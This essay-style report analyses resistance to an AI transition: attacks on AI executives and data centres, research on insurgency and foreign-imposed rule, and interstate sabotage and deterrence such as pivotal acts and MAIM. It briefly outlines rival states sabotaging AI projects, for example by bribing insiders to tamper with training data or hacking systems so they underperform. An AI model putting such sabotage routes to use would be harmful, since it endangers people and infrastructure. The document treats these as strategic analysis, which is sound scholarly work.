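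Job loss was not among the reported motives in these cases, so the attackers were unlike the labourers of 1830. They were more like the people who attacked phone masts, who also acted on what they thought a technology was doing or would do to everyone. But some of their concerns are much more reasonable than the 5G rumours, and many AI researchers share the fear of extinction.

### The accountability gap

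Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism scholar at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks AI is creating the conditions that have often preceded political violence. In his account, people must believe that a technology is doing serious harm, that they have no lawful way to stop it or get redress, and that they can identify who or what is responsible. He sees possible grievances in the economy, in how governments use or fail to control AI, and in people's private lives. He also thinks AI is spreading faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, so more people will conclude that they have no lawful recourse.

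Veilleux-Lepage uses the term "accountability gap" for cases where automation harms people but they can't point to anyone who made the decision. The engineers who designed an algorithm may have known nothing about the person whose benefits claim it rejects months later. Software may replace a worker without any manager having decided that this particular person should go. He argues that this gap shifts anger towards people and buildings that are easy to find, such as company executives, university researchers, local councillors and data centres. As the best-known targets improve their security, attackers may turn to others with less protection.

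He presents all this as a theoretical framework. He does not test it against a representative set of cases or claim to predict how much violence there will be, and he says that the conditions are necessary for violence but not sufficient. The theory would be difficult to test because it could fit almost any choice of target. According to the theory, a clear culprit makes violence more likely, but the lack of one leads people to attack a substitute.

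The recent attacks can also be explained without an accountability gap, because the attackers targeted people and firms with at least some responsibility for what they opposed. Altman runs OpenAI, Gibson had supported the data centre, and Equinix was hosting the AI campus in Meudon. A better test would be a case in which someone harmed by an automated decision attacked a target with little connection to that decision, but Veilleux-Lepage does not describe one.

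The evidence is also mixed on whether people turn to sabotage because lawful channels are closed to them. The Indianapolis shooting fits this explanation, because it came soon after an official backed a project that residents were protesting. But opponents of American data centres have often won through lawful means, and a better appeals process would not satisfy anarchists who reject the state on principle.

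If Veilleux-Lepage is right, though, a steward could, instead of asking for everyone's consent, make named officials answerable for what its systems do and give people who are harmed a quick way to challenge decisions. The Nottinghamshire knitters had no say in how the hosiers ran the trade, but the attacks eased when employers negotiated with them and resumed when the promises failed.

### Older movements and missing data

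Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, traces most of the recent violence to movements that already wanted to bring down technological society and now see AI as its leading symbol. He points in particular to anarchists who favour insurrection, eco-extremists who attack technology in defence of nature, and eco-fascists on the far right. They think of technology as a single machine in which people are only cogs, so they see data centres, power lines and robotics laboratories as parts of the same enemy.

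Many of these groups were active long before ChatGPT. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. One of them, in 2024, halted production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days and caused damage that Tesla put at several hundred million euros. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. The Mexican eco-extremist network Individualists Tending Towards the Wild claimed 48 attacks, including the murder of a nanotechnology scientist in 2011, but has been less active in recent years.

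Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage disagree less than this contrast suggests. Lubrano accepts that the suspects in San Francisco and Indianapolis may have had no ties to any movement, and he cites the accountability gap as a reason to expect more attacks. Veilleux-Lepage builds on Lubrano's earlier work but expects the anger to spread far beyond the older groups. The difference matters to a steward because broad consultation might calm newcomers who would stay within the law if they were less angry, but it would have little effect on a network that has been attacking railways and power lines for 15 years.

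It is hard to know which group is larger because nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. Lubrano (2026) points out in *A Silent Escalation* that researchers have often classified even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Existing databases file many other cases under labels such as left-wing or anarchist terrorism. Lubrano wants researchers to review and recode these records.

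He nevertheless describes the violence as escalating, which is hard to establish without such a count. The attack on Altman drew attention to incidents that would probably have gone unreported outside their region a few years earlier, so a list of recent cases would be longer even if the number of incidents had not changed. The list does show that attackers now choose AI targets, which were rarer when few people had heard of the companies involved.

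### Why so few people attack

A simple version of the legitimacy theory predicts far more violence than anyone has seen. In the Rutgers survey, 30 per cent of American adults were angry about AI, which would be about 80 million people nationally. Even if a hundred of them were prepared to commit sabotage, that would be one in 800,000. Disapproval is therefore almost useless for predicting who will attack, and a ten-point rise in a poll would be weak evidence about the risk of sabotage.

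People who disapprove have plenty of reasons to do nothing more. Most think violence is wrong, and the penalties are severe. Many still expect elections or the courts to help. Usually none of these reasons has stopped someone who does attack, so his ideology, his friends or his state of mind probably explain the attack better than a belief he shares with a third of the country.

Yet a small group can carry out sabotage. A single network cut off the electricity to 45,000 homes in Berlin, and about ten people vandalised two AI organisations in one night. Even a very small minority might therefore resist effectively if it found a vulnerable target.

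Public opinion could still affect what this minority can do. The Nottinghamshire Luddites lasted as long as they did partly because their neighbours would not inform on them. Something similar may be starting online, where Lubrano found people who welcomed the attack on Altman's home, including one who suggested it should happen every night. In an Emerson College poll a week after Mangione's crime, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 said the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. Approving of a crime in a survey is much easier than hiding the person who committed it, but the poll suggests that an attacker might find sympathisers. A steward's legitimacy may therefore do more to deprive saboteurs of public support than to change their minds.

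All of these attacks targeted people who were building or using a technology, so they provide evidence about imposed development but hardly any about imposed restraint. Opponents of an enforced pause would more likely evade it than break things. They might still attack the means of enforcement, as drivers sometimes vandalize speed cameras.

### How to police anti-technology extremism

Governments have reason to treat the attacks as a security problem. The damage in Berlin was serious, a list of executives' home addresses is alarming, and one well-publicised attack can inspire another. According to Lubrano, the US government's new counter-terrorism strategy makes far-left terrorism a top priority and describes Europe as an incubator of terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, attributes 36 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist groups.

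Lubrano argues that the American approach is a mistake. Most left-wing and anarchist attacks in Europe damage property and seldom cause casualties, while jihadist and right-wing terrorism kills far more people. Anti-technology violence also comes from people of differing ideologies, so agencies that look for it only on the left will miss some of it. He still supports stronger security for infrastructure and prominent people in the industry, and wants the authorities to dismantle violent networks.

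His main worry, which Veilleux-Lepage shares, is that governments will treat lawful critics as potential terrorists. Residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who warn about extinction already suspect that nobody in power is listening. If police put them under surveillance or politicians call them extremists, they will have more reason to think so, and violent groups will find it easier to recruit. Wilkins reports that American police have already arrested scores of people who protested at local meetings about data centres or defied the officials running the meetings.

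The best evidence for this view comes from movements against nuclear power. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared these movements and found that governments which talked to their opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. Where governments dismissed or repressed the movements, they became more radical. At a protest against a French reactor in 1977, police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100, and some activists later turned to sabotage. But governments may also use more force against movements that are already becoming violent, which would produce the same pattern even if repression had no effect.

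English history offers some evidence that force can stop sabotage. Troops and the threat of the gallows subdued the East Midlands in 1812, and the army ended the Swing riots. But in both cases the authorities used far harsher punishments than a modern democracy would accept, and in Nottingham they lost the informants they needed to catch the people responsible. Similarly, in the experiments on punishment described earlier, people who saw nothing wrong with an act thought less of the authority that punished it.

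Separating violent extremists from lawful critics is difficult. Since future attackers may not belong to any organisation, Veilleux-Lepage advises the security services to monitor grievances, including talk of lost jobs, lost status and a lack of accountability. But trade unions, residents' groups and AI safety researchers often talk about the same things, so an agency that followed his advice closely would also watch people he wants governments to leave alone.

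## Could resistance to an AI transition become an insurgency?

Individuals and small cells carried out the recent attacks on AI companies and data centres. An insurgency, meaning sustained and organised armed resistance to a governing authority, would be far larger and perhaps the most dangerous way for people to reject a steward. Political scientists disagree about whether injustice causes insurgencies, but their evidence is the closest we have to a test of whether an illegitimate transition could start one.

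### Weak states or excluded groups

Fearon and Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) covers 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. It counts 127 civil wars, each of which killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. Its main analysis leaves out 13 anticolonial wars and examines which features of a country predicted a war.

Poverty was among the strongest predictors. The odds of a war starting in a given year were 41 per cent higher when income per person was $1,000 lower (in 1985 dollars). The table shows the estimated risk for an otherwise typical country.

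| Feature of the country | Chance of a civil war starting within ten years (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| Income of $573 per person (tenth percentile) | 18 |
| Income of $1,995 (median) | 11 |
| Income of $9,505 (ninetieth percentile) | 1 |
| No mountains | 6.5 |
| About half mountainous | 13.2 |

The odds of civil war were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence, when its army was untested and the former imperial power had left. But measures of grievance barely predicted civil war. At a given level of income, dictatorships had no more civil wars than democracies. Ethnic diversity, income inequality and discrimination against minority languages or religions also made no clear difference.

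Fearon and Laitin argue that anger is too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not another, since 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a destructive war going. A government could easily destroy a force that small if it could find it, so the rebels need mountains, a foreign refuge or neighbours who keep quiet. In Nottinghamshire, sympathy kept the Luddites' neighbours quiet, but Fearon and Laitin think fear works just as well. Rebels who know a village can find out who informed on them and threaten revenge.

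The European empires fit this account. They faced little active rebellion for many years before the Second World War, and Fearon and Laitin see no sign that oppression suddenly increased after it. But the war had weakened the imperial powers, and the new United Nations system supported independence movements. On this view, a steward that many people hated might face no armed resistance until something weakened it.

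Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug reply in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* that earlier researchers missed the effect of grievances because they measured inequality between individuals, whereas organised groups fight civil wars. Suppose half of a country's people earn 10 and the other half earn 30. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, is the same whether the poor all belong to one ethnic group and the rich to another, or each group is half poor and half rich. But in the first case the poorer group earns half the national average, while in the second both groups have the same average income, so neither has reason to resent the other's.

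The same three researchers tested this in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, using 183 conflicts that began between 1960 and 2005. They measured the size of the largest ethnic group that faced political discrimination, and how far the poorest group's income fell below the national average. The yearly chance of an ethnic war for control of the government was under 0.3 per cent in countries with very little discrimination and 1.3 per cent in those with a great deal. Countries where an ethnic group was much poorer than the national average had more separatist wars.

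Their data included conflicts that killed as few as 25 people in a year, so they repeated the test with Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars. Severe discrimination still roughly doubled the risk. The two teams therefore disagree mainly because they measured grievance differently.

The improvement in forecasting was modest. Buhaug and colleagues used data up to 1999 to predict which of 130 countries would have a new conflict in the following decade. The model with group measures identified 8 of the 26 countries that did, compared with 4 for a conventional model. It also wrongly predicted conflict in 9 others.

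Political exclusion could be a result of war as well as a cause. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces the events that led to 15 major post-Cold War civil wars, all involving rebels from excluded groups. In nine cases, people mobilised against their exclusion before the war, and the government made things worse with indiscriminate violence or an erratic mixture of concessions and refusals. In the other six, earlier fighting had produced the exclusion. Since all 15 cases ended in war, they can't show how often excluded groups stay peaceful.

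Exclusion probably motivates people to fight, and a weak state makes it easier for them to do so. In Buhaug and colleagues' model, poor countries still had more wars after accounting for grievances. Neither team measured whether people thought the government had a right to rule. Exclusion deprives people of jobs and safety as well as making the government look illegitimate, so even the studies that support a role for grievance can't isolate the effect of legitimacy.

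### Foreign-imposed governments

For most of the world, the steward of an AI transition would be foreign. The closest precedent may be foreign-imposed regime change, in which one state removes another's leader by force or threats but leaves the country formally independent. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Downes and Monten) compares countries that experienced this in the twentieth century with similar countries that did not. On average, regime change did little to make countries more democratic. It worked better where the intervening state built new institutions in a rich, fairly homogeneous country with some experience of democracy, such as West Germany or Japan after 1945.

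Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds their argument persuasive but notes that it omits military interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one in Bosnia. Some of these were followed by stable democracies, so a broader definition of intervention might make it look more successful.

A country can stay undemocratic without having a civil war, so Downes also studied violence. *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Bunk's extract from his 2011 essay, reports that more than 40 per cent of countries that underwent an imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. Some would probably have had one anyway, because interveners tend to choose weak or unstable targets.

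Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success*, describes two ways regime change leads to violence, according to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021). First, the defeated army may break up, leaving trained soldiers free to start an insurgency. Second, the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the local population, and may lose power by disappointing either. A government that enforced an AI pause because a great power demanded it would have a milder version of the second problem.

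Peic and Reiter's *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* finds that regime change that causes a civil war almost always involves both a war between states, which damages the target's ability to govern, and a change in the target's political institutions as well as its leader. Downes instead considers replacing one leader with another the type of regime change most likely to lead to civil war. The disagreement may partly reflect different periods and definitions, but it means nobody can confidently recommend a safe way to impose a government.

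As a check, Peic and Reiter also added 15 countries that were under foreign occupation or annexation in the 1930s and 1940s, mostly by Nazi Germany. Few governments have had less legitimacy among the people they ruled, and several of these countries had armed resistance movements. But Peic and Reiter recorded the start of a civil war only in Yugoslavia. Similarly, Fearon and Laitin recorded no civil wars in the Soviet Union's Eastern European satellites before 1991. Overwhelming force can apparently prevent a full-scale war even when the ruler has little legitimacy.

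### Iraq after 2003

The American-led coalition that invaded Iraq in March 2003 defeated the Iraqi army within weeks but had too few troops to control the country. Many Iraqi soldiers went home, and looters emptied unguarded weapons depots. In May, the head of the occupation, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party from public jobs and formally dissolved the army. Downes emphasises that the army had already fallen apart, though Bremer's order made matters worse.

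Sunni Arabs, a minority that had dominated the old regime, lost the most. Former Ba'athist soldiers took up arms to expel the Americans and restore Sunni rule, and the violence grew into a war between Sunnis and Shias. According to Downes and Monten, the Iraq war killed about 4,500 American military personnel and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Ten years after the invasion, Iraq was barely more democratic than before it.

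Both accounts of civil war would have predicted trouble, because the state had collapsed and a powerful group had suddenly lost its position. In Buhaug and colleagues' main model, the odds of a conflict were about 2.4 times higher if an ethnic group had lost political status in the previous year, although the effect was much weaker for large wars.

The effect of legitimacy is harder to isolate, because a Sunni officer lost his salary, rank and security just as he came under a government he considered illegitimate. Most Kurds, who had suffered terribly under Saddam, welcomed the invasion, and their region largely escaped the insurgency. The same foreign power imposed the change on both groups, so imposition alone can't explain why one of them rebelled. In 2007, violence fell sharply after the United States sent more troops and began paying Sunni fighters to guard their own areas. Many of these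 fighters were former insurgents, so some were evidently willing to work with an occupier they had recently fought.

A steward that forcibly closed rival AI projects could repeat part of Paul Bremer's mistake in disbanding the Iraqi army, by leaving thousands of highly skilled people unemployed and resentful. Where the Iraqi soldiers had rifles, these people would have computers and good job prospects, so they would be more likely to continue AI work in secret or abroad than to start a guerrilla war. Paying them to work on AI safety might still be wise.

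### When people accept foreign rulers

Hechter (2013) argues in *Alien Rule* that foreign rulers can become legitimate if they govern effectively and fairly. By this he means that the economy grows, the government provides plenty of public goods that suit the local culture, and its procedures are fair.

By the 1190s, rival clans had brought the Republic of Genoa close to civil war. In 1194, the Genoese brought in a *podestà*, a nobleman from another city who governed for a year with a few judges and about 20 soldiers. He could not marry into a Genoese family or do business in the city, and he had to leave when his term ended. The economic historian Avner Greif has argued that this small force kept the peace because it could tip the balance against any clan that attacked another, but was too weak to seize the city for itself. Genoa kept the system, with interruptions, for well over a century.

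A foreign ruler had an advantage in Genoa, because no clan would have trusted a ruler from another clan. AI companies and governments might likewise more readily accept an international inspectorate with no stake in any laboratory than a rival's promise to enforce a pause fairly. But the Genoese had agreed to the arrangement, so their experience is more useful for designing a neutral authority than for winning over people who never consented.

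Hechter also discusses China in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when foreigners ran the Maritime Customs Service under mostly British leadership. Even Chinese historians who regard the service as a tool of imperialism praise its lack of corruption, according to Columbia University Press' *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*. But much of its revenue secured loans from Western banks and paid the interest on them. Honest administration had made foreign control useful, but it did not settle who should be in charge. Nationalists challenged the service in the 1920s and 1930s, as Brunero describes in her history of it.

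A company or government that built superintelligence might count as effective if the technology made people much richer. An enforced pause would be at a disadvantage because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster that people would never see. Hechter's cases show that people sometimes accept foreign rule, but there are too few cases to show how often good government would be enough to win that acceptance.

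### Why an uprising can come as a surprise

People who live under a powerful ruler have good reason to hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In his account, each person who pretends to support the government makes others feel more alone in opposing it, so a regime can look secure while most people privately want it gone. In a survey a few months after the East German revolution of 1989, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said that a year earlier they had expected it.

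The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how little it can take to start an uprising. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they join. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

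If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act. The number of rioters would fall from 100 to 1, although the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

If an outsider then joins the lone rioter, the two people with thresholds of 2 follow, making four rioters. That is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4 to join, and the riot again spreads to everyone. One agitator can therefore determine whether a riot spreads through one crowd but make no difference in another that looks almost identical.

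No opinion poll could detect the difference between these two crowds. A forecaster who relied on average anger would assign both the same risk, and might later describe the riot as inevitable. Polls about AI can help identify places where many people are close to acting, but they can't predict when an uprising will start. A sudden riot also wouldn't prove that public opinion had changed.

Real crowds are less fragile than this one, because people's thresholds don't form a perfect chain and few people can see everyone else. Americans express their dislike of AI openly, so Kuran's idea probably applies better to authoritarian countries, or to a future in which criticising the steward is dangerous. But a pollster who learns that Americans are angry still doesn't know what would make them protest.

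Granovetter's model explains how a crowd could fill a city square in one evening. It is less useful for explaining insurgency, which requires people to keep risking their lives for years after most of the crowd has left.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Opponents also have a practical reason to avoid armed struggle. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

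Chenoweth and Stephan think that higher participation explains much of the advantage nonviolent campaigns have over violent ones. Parents, students and pensioners can join a strike or boycott, but few of them can join a guerrilla band. A large and varied movement also has more connections to soldiers and officials, who may hesitate to attack people they know. The advantage was smaller against foreign occupiers, who depend less on local cooperation, so it might also be smaller against a steward in another country.

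Critics have questioned both the comparison between violent and nonviolent movements and the way movements are labelled. People may choose peaceful methods where they already have a good chance of success, and take up arms where peaceful protest has failed. Small nonviolent movements that collapse early may also be missing from the data. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that many supposedly nonviolent movements included riots or stone-throwing, and that riots were associated with political liberalisation in authoritarian countries.

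More recent campaigns have done worse. By Chenoweth's own count, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and about 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded in the 2010s. This weakens the case for optimism about peaceful protest. Violence still looks less likely to succeed, but angry people may choose it anyway.

### What an AI transition would supply

AI could create several of the usual grievances behind insurgencies. If it destroyed jobs much faster than people could find new ones, armed groups might recruit more easily. Whole countries might have no say in how anyone used superintelligence and receive little of the wealth it produced. That would resemble the exclusion in Buhaug and colleagues' studies, but on a global scale. However, a country that objects already has a government and usually an army, so it could resist without an insurgency. It could also shelter and arm rebels elsewhere.

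Rebels in a rich country would lack most of what they needed. Police and roads reach nearly everywhere, and AI-assisted surveillance could make hiding harder. Many people who lost office jobs would live in cities, where a neighbour can inform on a rebel with less fear of revenge. People hurt by AI are also scattered across professions, regions and political parties, and they have no common organisation that could command fighters.

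A severe economic shock would not necessarily change this. By Fearon and Laitin's estimates, halving a country's income from $9,505 per person would raise its risk of civil war over ten years from 1 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. This probably exaggerates the danger, because a rich country would keep its roads, records and police for some time after its economy shrank. The estimates also come largely from comparisons between rich and poor countries, and there is weaker evidence that a change in a country's income alters its risk.

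An AI transition would favour some kinds of violence more than others:

| Kind of violence | What it requires | What an AI transition might contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riot | A crowd that is angry for a few hours or days | Sudden job losses in one area, or an accident |
| Terrorism | A few people prepared to attack a target to frighten or influence others | Well-known executives and exposed infrastructure |
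| Insurgency | Hundreds of fighters, money and somewhere to hide for years | Recruits and foreign backing, mainly where the state is already weak |

Terrorism and riots are therefore much more likely than insurgency in the countries that lead AI development. Small groups have already attacked AI targets, and in the Swing riots, machines led to widespread disorder without a lasting war. Terrorism could still do great harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in one day, and they appear as a civil war in the United States in the dataset that Buhaug and colleagues used. Al-Qaeda controlled no American territory, but it had a sanctuary in Afghanistan. Hackers could likewise attack a steward's computers from a country that refused to arrest them.

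Insurgency would be more likely in poor countries with weak governments, especially if AI destroyed an industry that funded much of the state. Foreign support for the government might reduce this risk. Before 1990, civil wars began about a quarter as often in France's former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa as in the rest of the region. Fearon and Laitin suggest this was because France was ready to send troops to protect the rulers of its former colonies. A steward could offer similar protection, but it might then be supporting governments that exclude the people most likely to rebel.

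An invasion would be the most direct route from an AI transition to an insurgency. If a coalition overthrew a government for refusing to stop a forbidden AI project, it would risk disbanding the country's army and installing a leader who depended on it, much as the United States did in Iraq. A limited strike on a data centre would be dangerous for other reasons, but it would leave the country's government and police in place.

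## Would rival states race against or sabotage a project they reject?

Foreign governments can resist an AI project in ways that angry citizens can't. They can pay for a competing project, steal the leading project's software, hack its data centres or, in the worst case, bomb them. A government might do so because it thinks nobody had the right to start the project, or because it fears what the owners will do if they succeed. Perceived legitimacy might win over a government with the first objection, but a frightened government might sabotage the project even if parliaments around the world had approved it.

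It is hard to tell from a government's statements whether it fears a project or objects to having had no say, because a government that fears a project has good reason to call it illegitimate too. A more useful question is what would satisfy the government. If it mainly objects to having had no say, a vote or a seat on the governing board might be enough. If it is afraid, it will want to know whether it could still defend itself after the project succeeded, and losing a fair vote would not reassure it.

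### Planning to shut everyone else down

A pivotal act would give rivals both reasons to resist. The first project to build safe and very powerful AI would use it to disable all the others, perhaps by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argues that a laboratory would do harm just by intending such an act. Staff who changed jobs would reveal the plan, and other laboratories would conclude that the winner would take everything. They would race harder, take more risks and fear for their physical safety. The laboratory itself would feel pressure to use its technology hastily, before competitors could defend themselves.

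Advocates of a pivotal act argue that unsafe AI could kill everyone, and that if the first safe project lets the others continue, one of them will eventually build something unsafe. Critch accepts both points but denies that the first project must therefore use force. It could instead show what its systems can do to neutral and influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. He even supports developing tools to destroy hardware in an emergency, provided AI companies are not the ones planning to build them.

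Some readers replied that advocates of a pivotal act were much more pessimistic about persuading governments, not mistaken in their logic. Telling these advocates that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the United Nations to do it. Others pointed out that governments hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its risks are easier to understand than AI's. But force doesn't remove the need for persuasion. A company that destroyed the world's AI chips would make enemies of most governments, and would then have to stop them from building new ones.

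Another reader objected to the word "legitimate", which Critch had used to describe the regulation he wanted. Someone who says a new COVID test isn't legitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects or that the regulator hasn't approved it, and the word doesn't distinguish between these complaints. Critch agreed and changed his text to refer to "consensual actors" instead.

The same confusion could arise between states. If Beijing called an American superintelligence project illegitimate, it might mean that the project was unsafe, that it broke international law, that nobody had consulted China, or that it would leave China defenceless. Better engineering might address the safety concerns, and talks might address the lack of consultation, but neither would make China less vulnerable.

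Critch was writing mainly about companies, and he offers reasoning rather than evidence. Good intentions probably matter less among states, because a government that gave up the idea of a pivotal act would still be able to carry one out, and its next leader could revive the plan.

### Why rivals may not believe a promise

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible governments ever fight, since war is so costly that there should always be some peaceful deal both sides prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later, because no higher authority would enforce it.

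For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90 per cent of this year, so that keeping it for ever is worth 10. The rising state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on. If the declining state would lose 1 from the fighting itself, war now is worth 4 to it (half of 10, minus 1). Waiting is worth at most 1, which it gets if the rising state lets it have the whole prize this year. From next year, a war would be worth nothing to the declining state (a tenth of 10, minus 1), so the rising state could demand everything.

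In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, δ is the value of next year relative to this one, and c is the harm a war would do to the declining state. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

The declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion or think its rival is greedy. Fearon thinks this helps to explain why German leaders, who feared Russia's growing power, were willing to risk a war in 1914, though he doubts that this alone caused the war. Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label, so an explanation should identify which promise a state can't make believable, and why.

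*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has built it. Suppose a rival's security is worth 100 now and the steward's project has a 50 per cent chance of success. If the project succeeds, the rival's security falls to 90 if the steward keeps its promises and to 20 if it breaks them. Sabotage would reduce the rival's security by 15 and cut the project's chance of success to 20 per cent.

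A rival with no trust in the steward expects 60 from waiting (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) and 69 from sabotage (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 15), so it chooses sabotage. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the steward will keep its promises, waiting is worth 77.5 and sabotage 76, so it waits. It switches from sabotage to waiting when it puts that chance at about 43 per cent.

These figures are illustrative and assume that the steward would honour its promise even to a rival that had attempted sabotage. If sabotage cancelled the promise, the rival would have more to lose by attacking and would wait once its trust exceeded about 26 per cent. The next table keeps the original assumption and changes one figure at a time.

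| Change to the example | Trust needed for the rival to wait (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43 |
| Kept promises leave the rival with 100 instead of 90 | 38 |
| Broken promises leave it with 30 instead of 20 | 33 |
| Sabotage costs it 20 instead of 15 | 19 |
| Sabotage costs it 10 instead of 15 | 67 |

Other countries' views of the project's legitimacy could affect whether a rival sabotages it, even if the rival acts only out of fear and its own opinion of the steward doesn't change. If most governments thought the project legitimate, they might punish a saboteur with sanctions, but they might look away or help if they thought it an outrage.

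### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another pursue superintelligence alone. If the project succeeded, its owner could dominate everyone else, and if the owner lost control of the AI, everyone might die. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Every government can foresee this, which should deter them all from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

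A rival would probably begin with spying. It could next bribe an insider to tamper with the training data, or hack the system so that the finished AI performed badly. After that it could openly attack the cooling equipment or a nearby power station, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Burying a data centre would make it safer, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

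Many critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, an attack everyone can recognise, and that AI development has no equivalent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds that the proposal doesn't yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to strike, so each would watch the other with near-paranoia.

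There is also nothing like nuclear retaliation to restrain the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable a prize would have to be before a nuclear first strike was worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's up-front loss from striking. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, and 9,100 if the chance is 10 per cent. Submarines and hidden missiles deter a strike by making π small. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser can't strike back.

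Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their proposal doesn't depend on retaliation, because rivals would act before the project was complete. Their suggested red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly where the limit is, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

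This is partly a dispute about legitimacy. Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to become more tolerant of sabotage as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. If they are right, fear could lead other countries to see an attack on a steward's project as justified, even if the steward had followed every accepted procedure.

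In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts the assumption behind all this, that superintelligence would leave rivals helpless. He argues that even a brilliant AI could not reliably find and destroy a well-hidden nuclear force, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance. A country facing perfect missile defences could still smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea is far poorer than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

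If Fearon is right, a rival with nuclear weapons would keep much of its security even if the steward broke every promise. In the worked example, the rival never gains from sabotage if broken promises would still leave it with 50 or more. But Mueller, in the same volume, points out that peace depends on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to make their missiles useless, they might attack even if they were wrong. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AI, although companies seeking investors have a strong incentive to do so.

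### Restraint and reassurance

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, on these assumptions, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals failed to see what was at stake, if it could hide an enormous building programme, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, in which case the United States might lose.

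They conclude that the leading powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would stop if it expected the other to stop. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, the chance of the rival holding back would have to be more than 50 per cent. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

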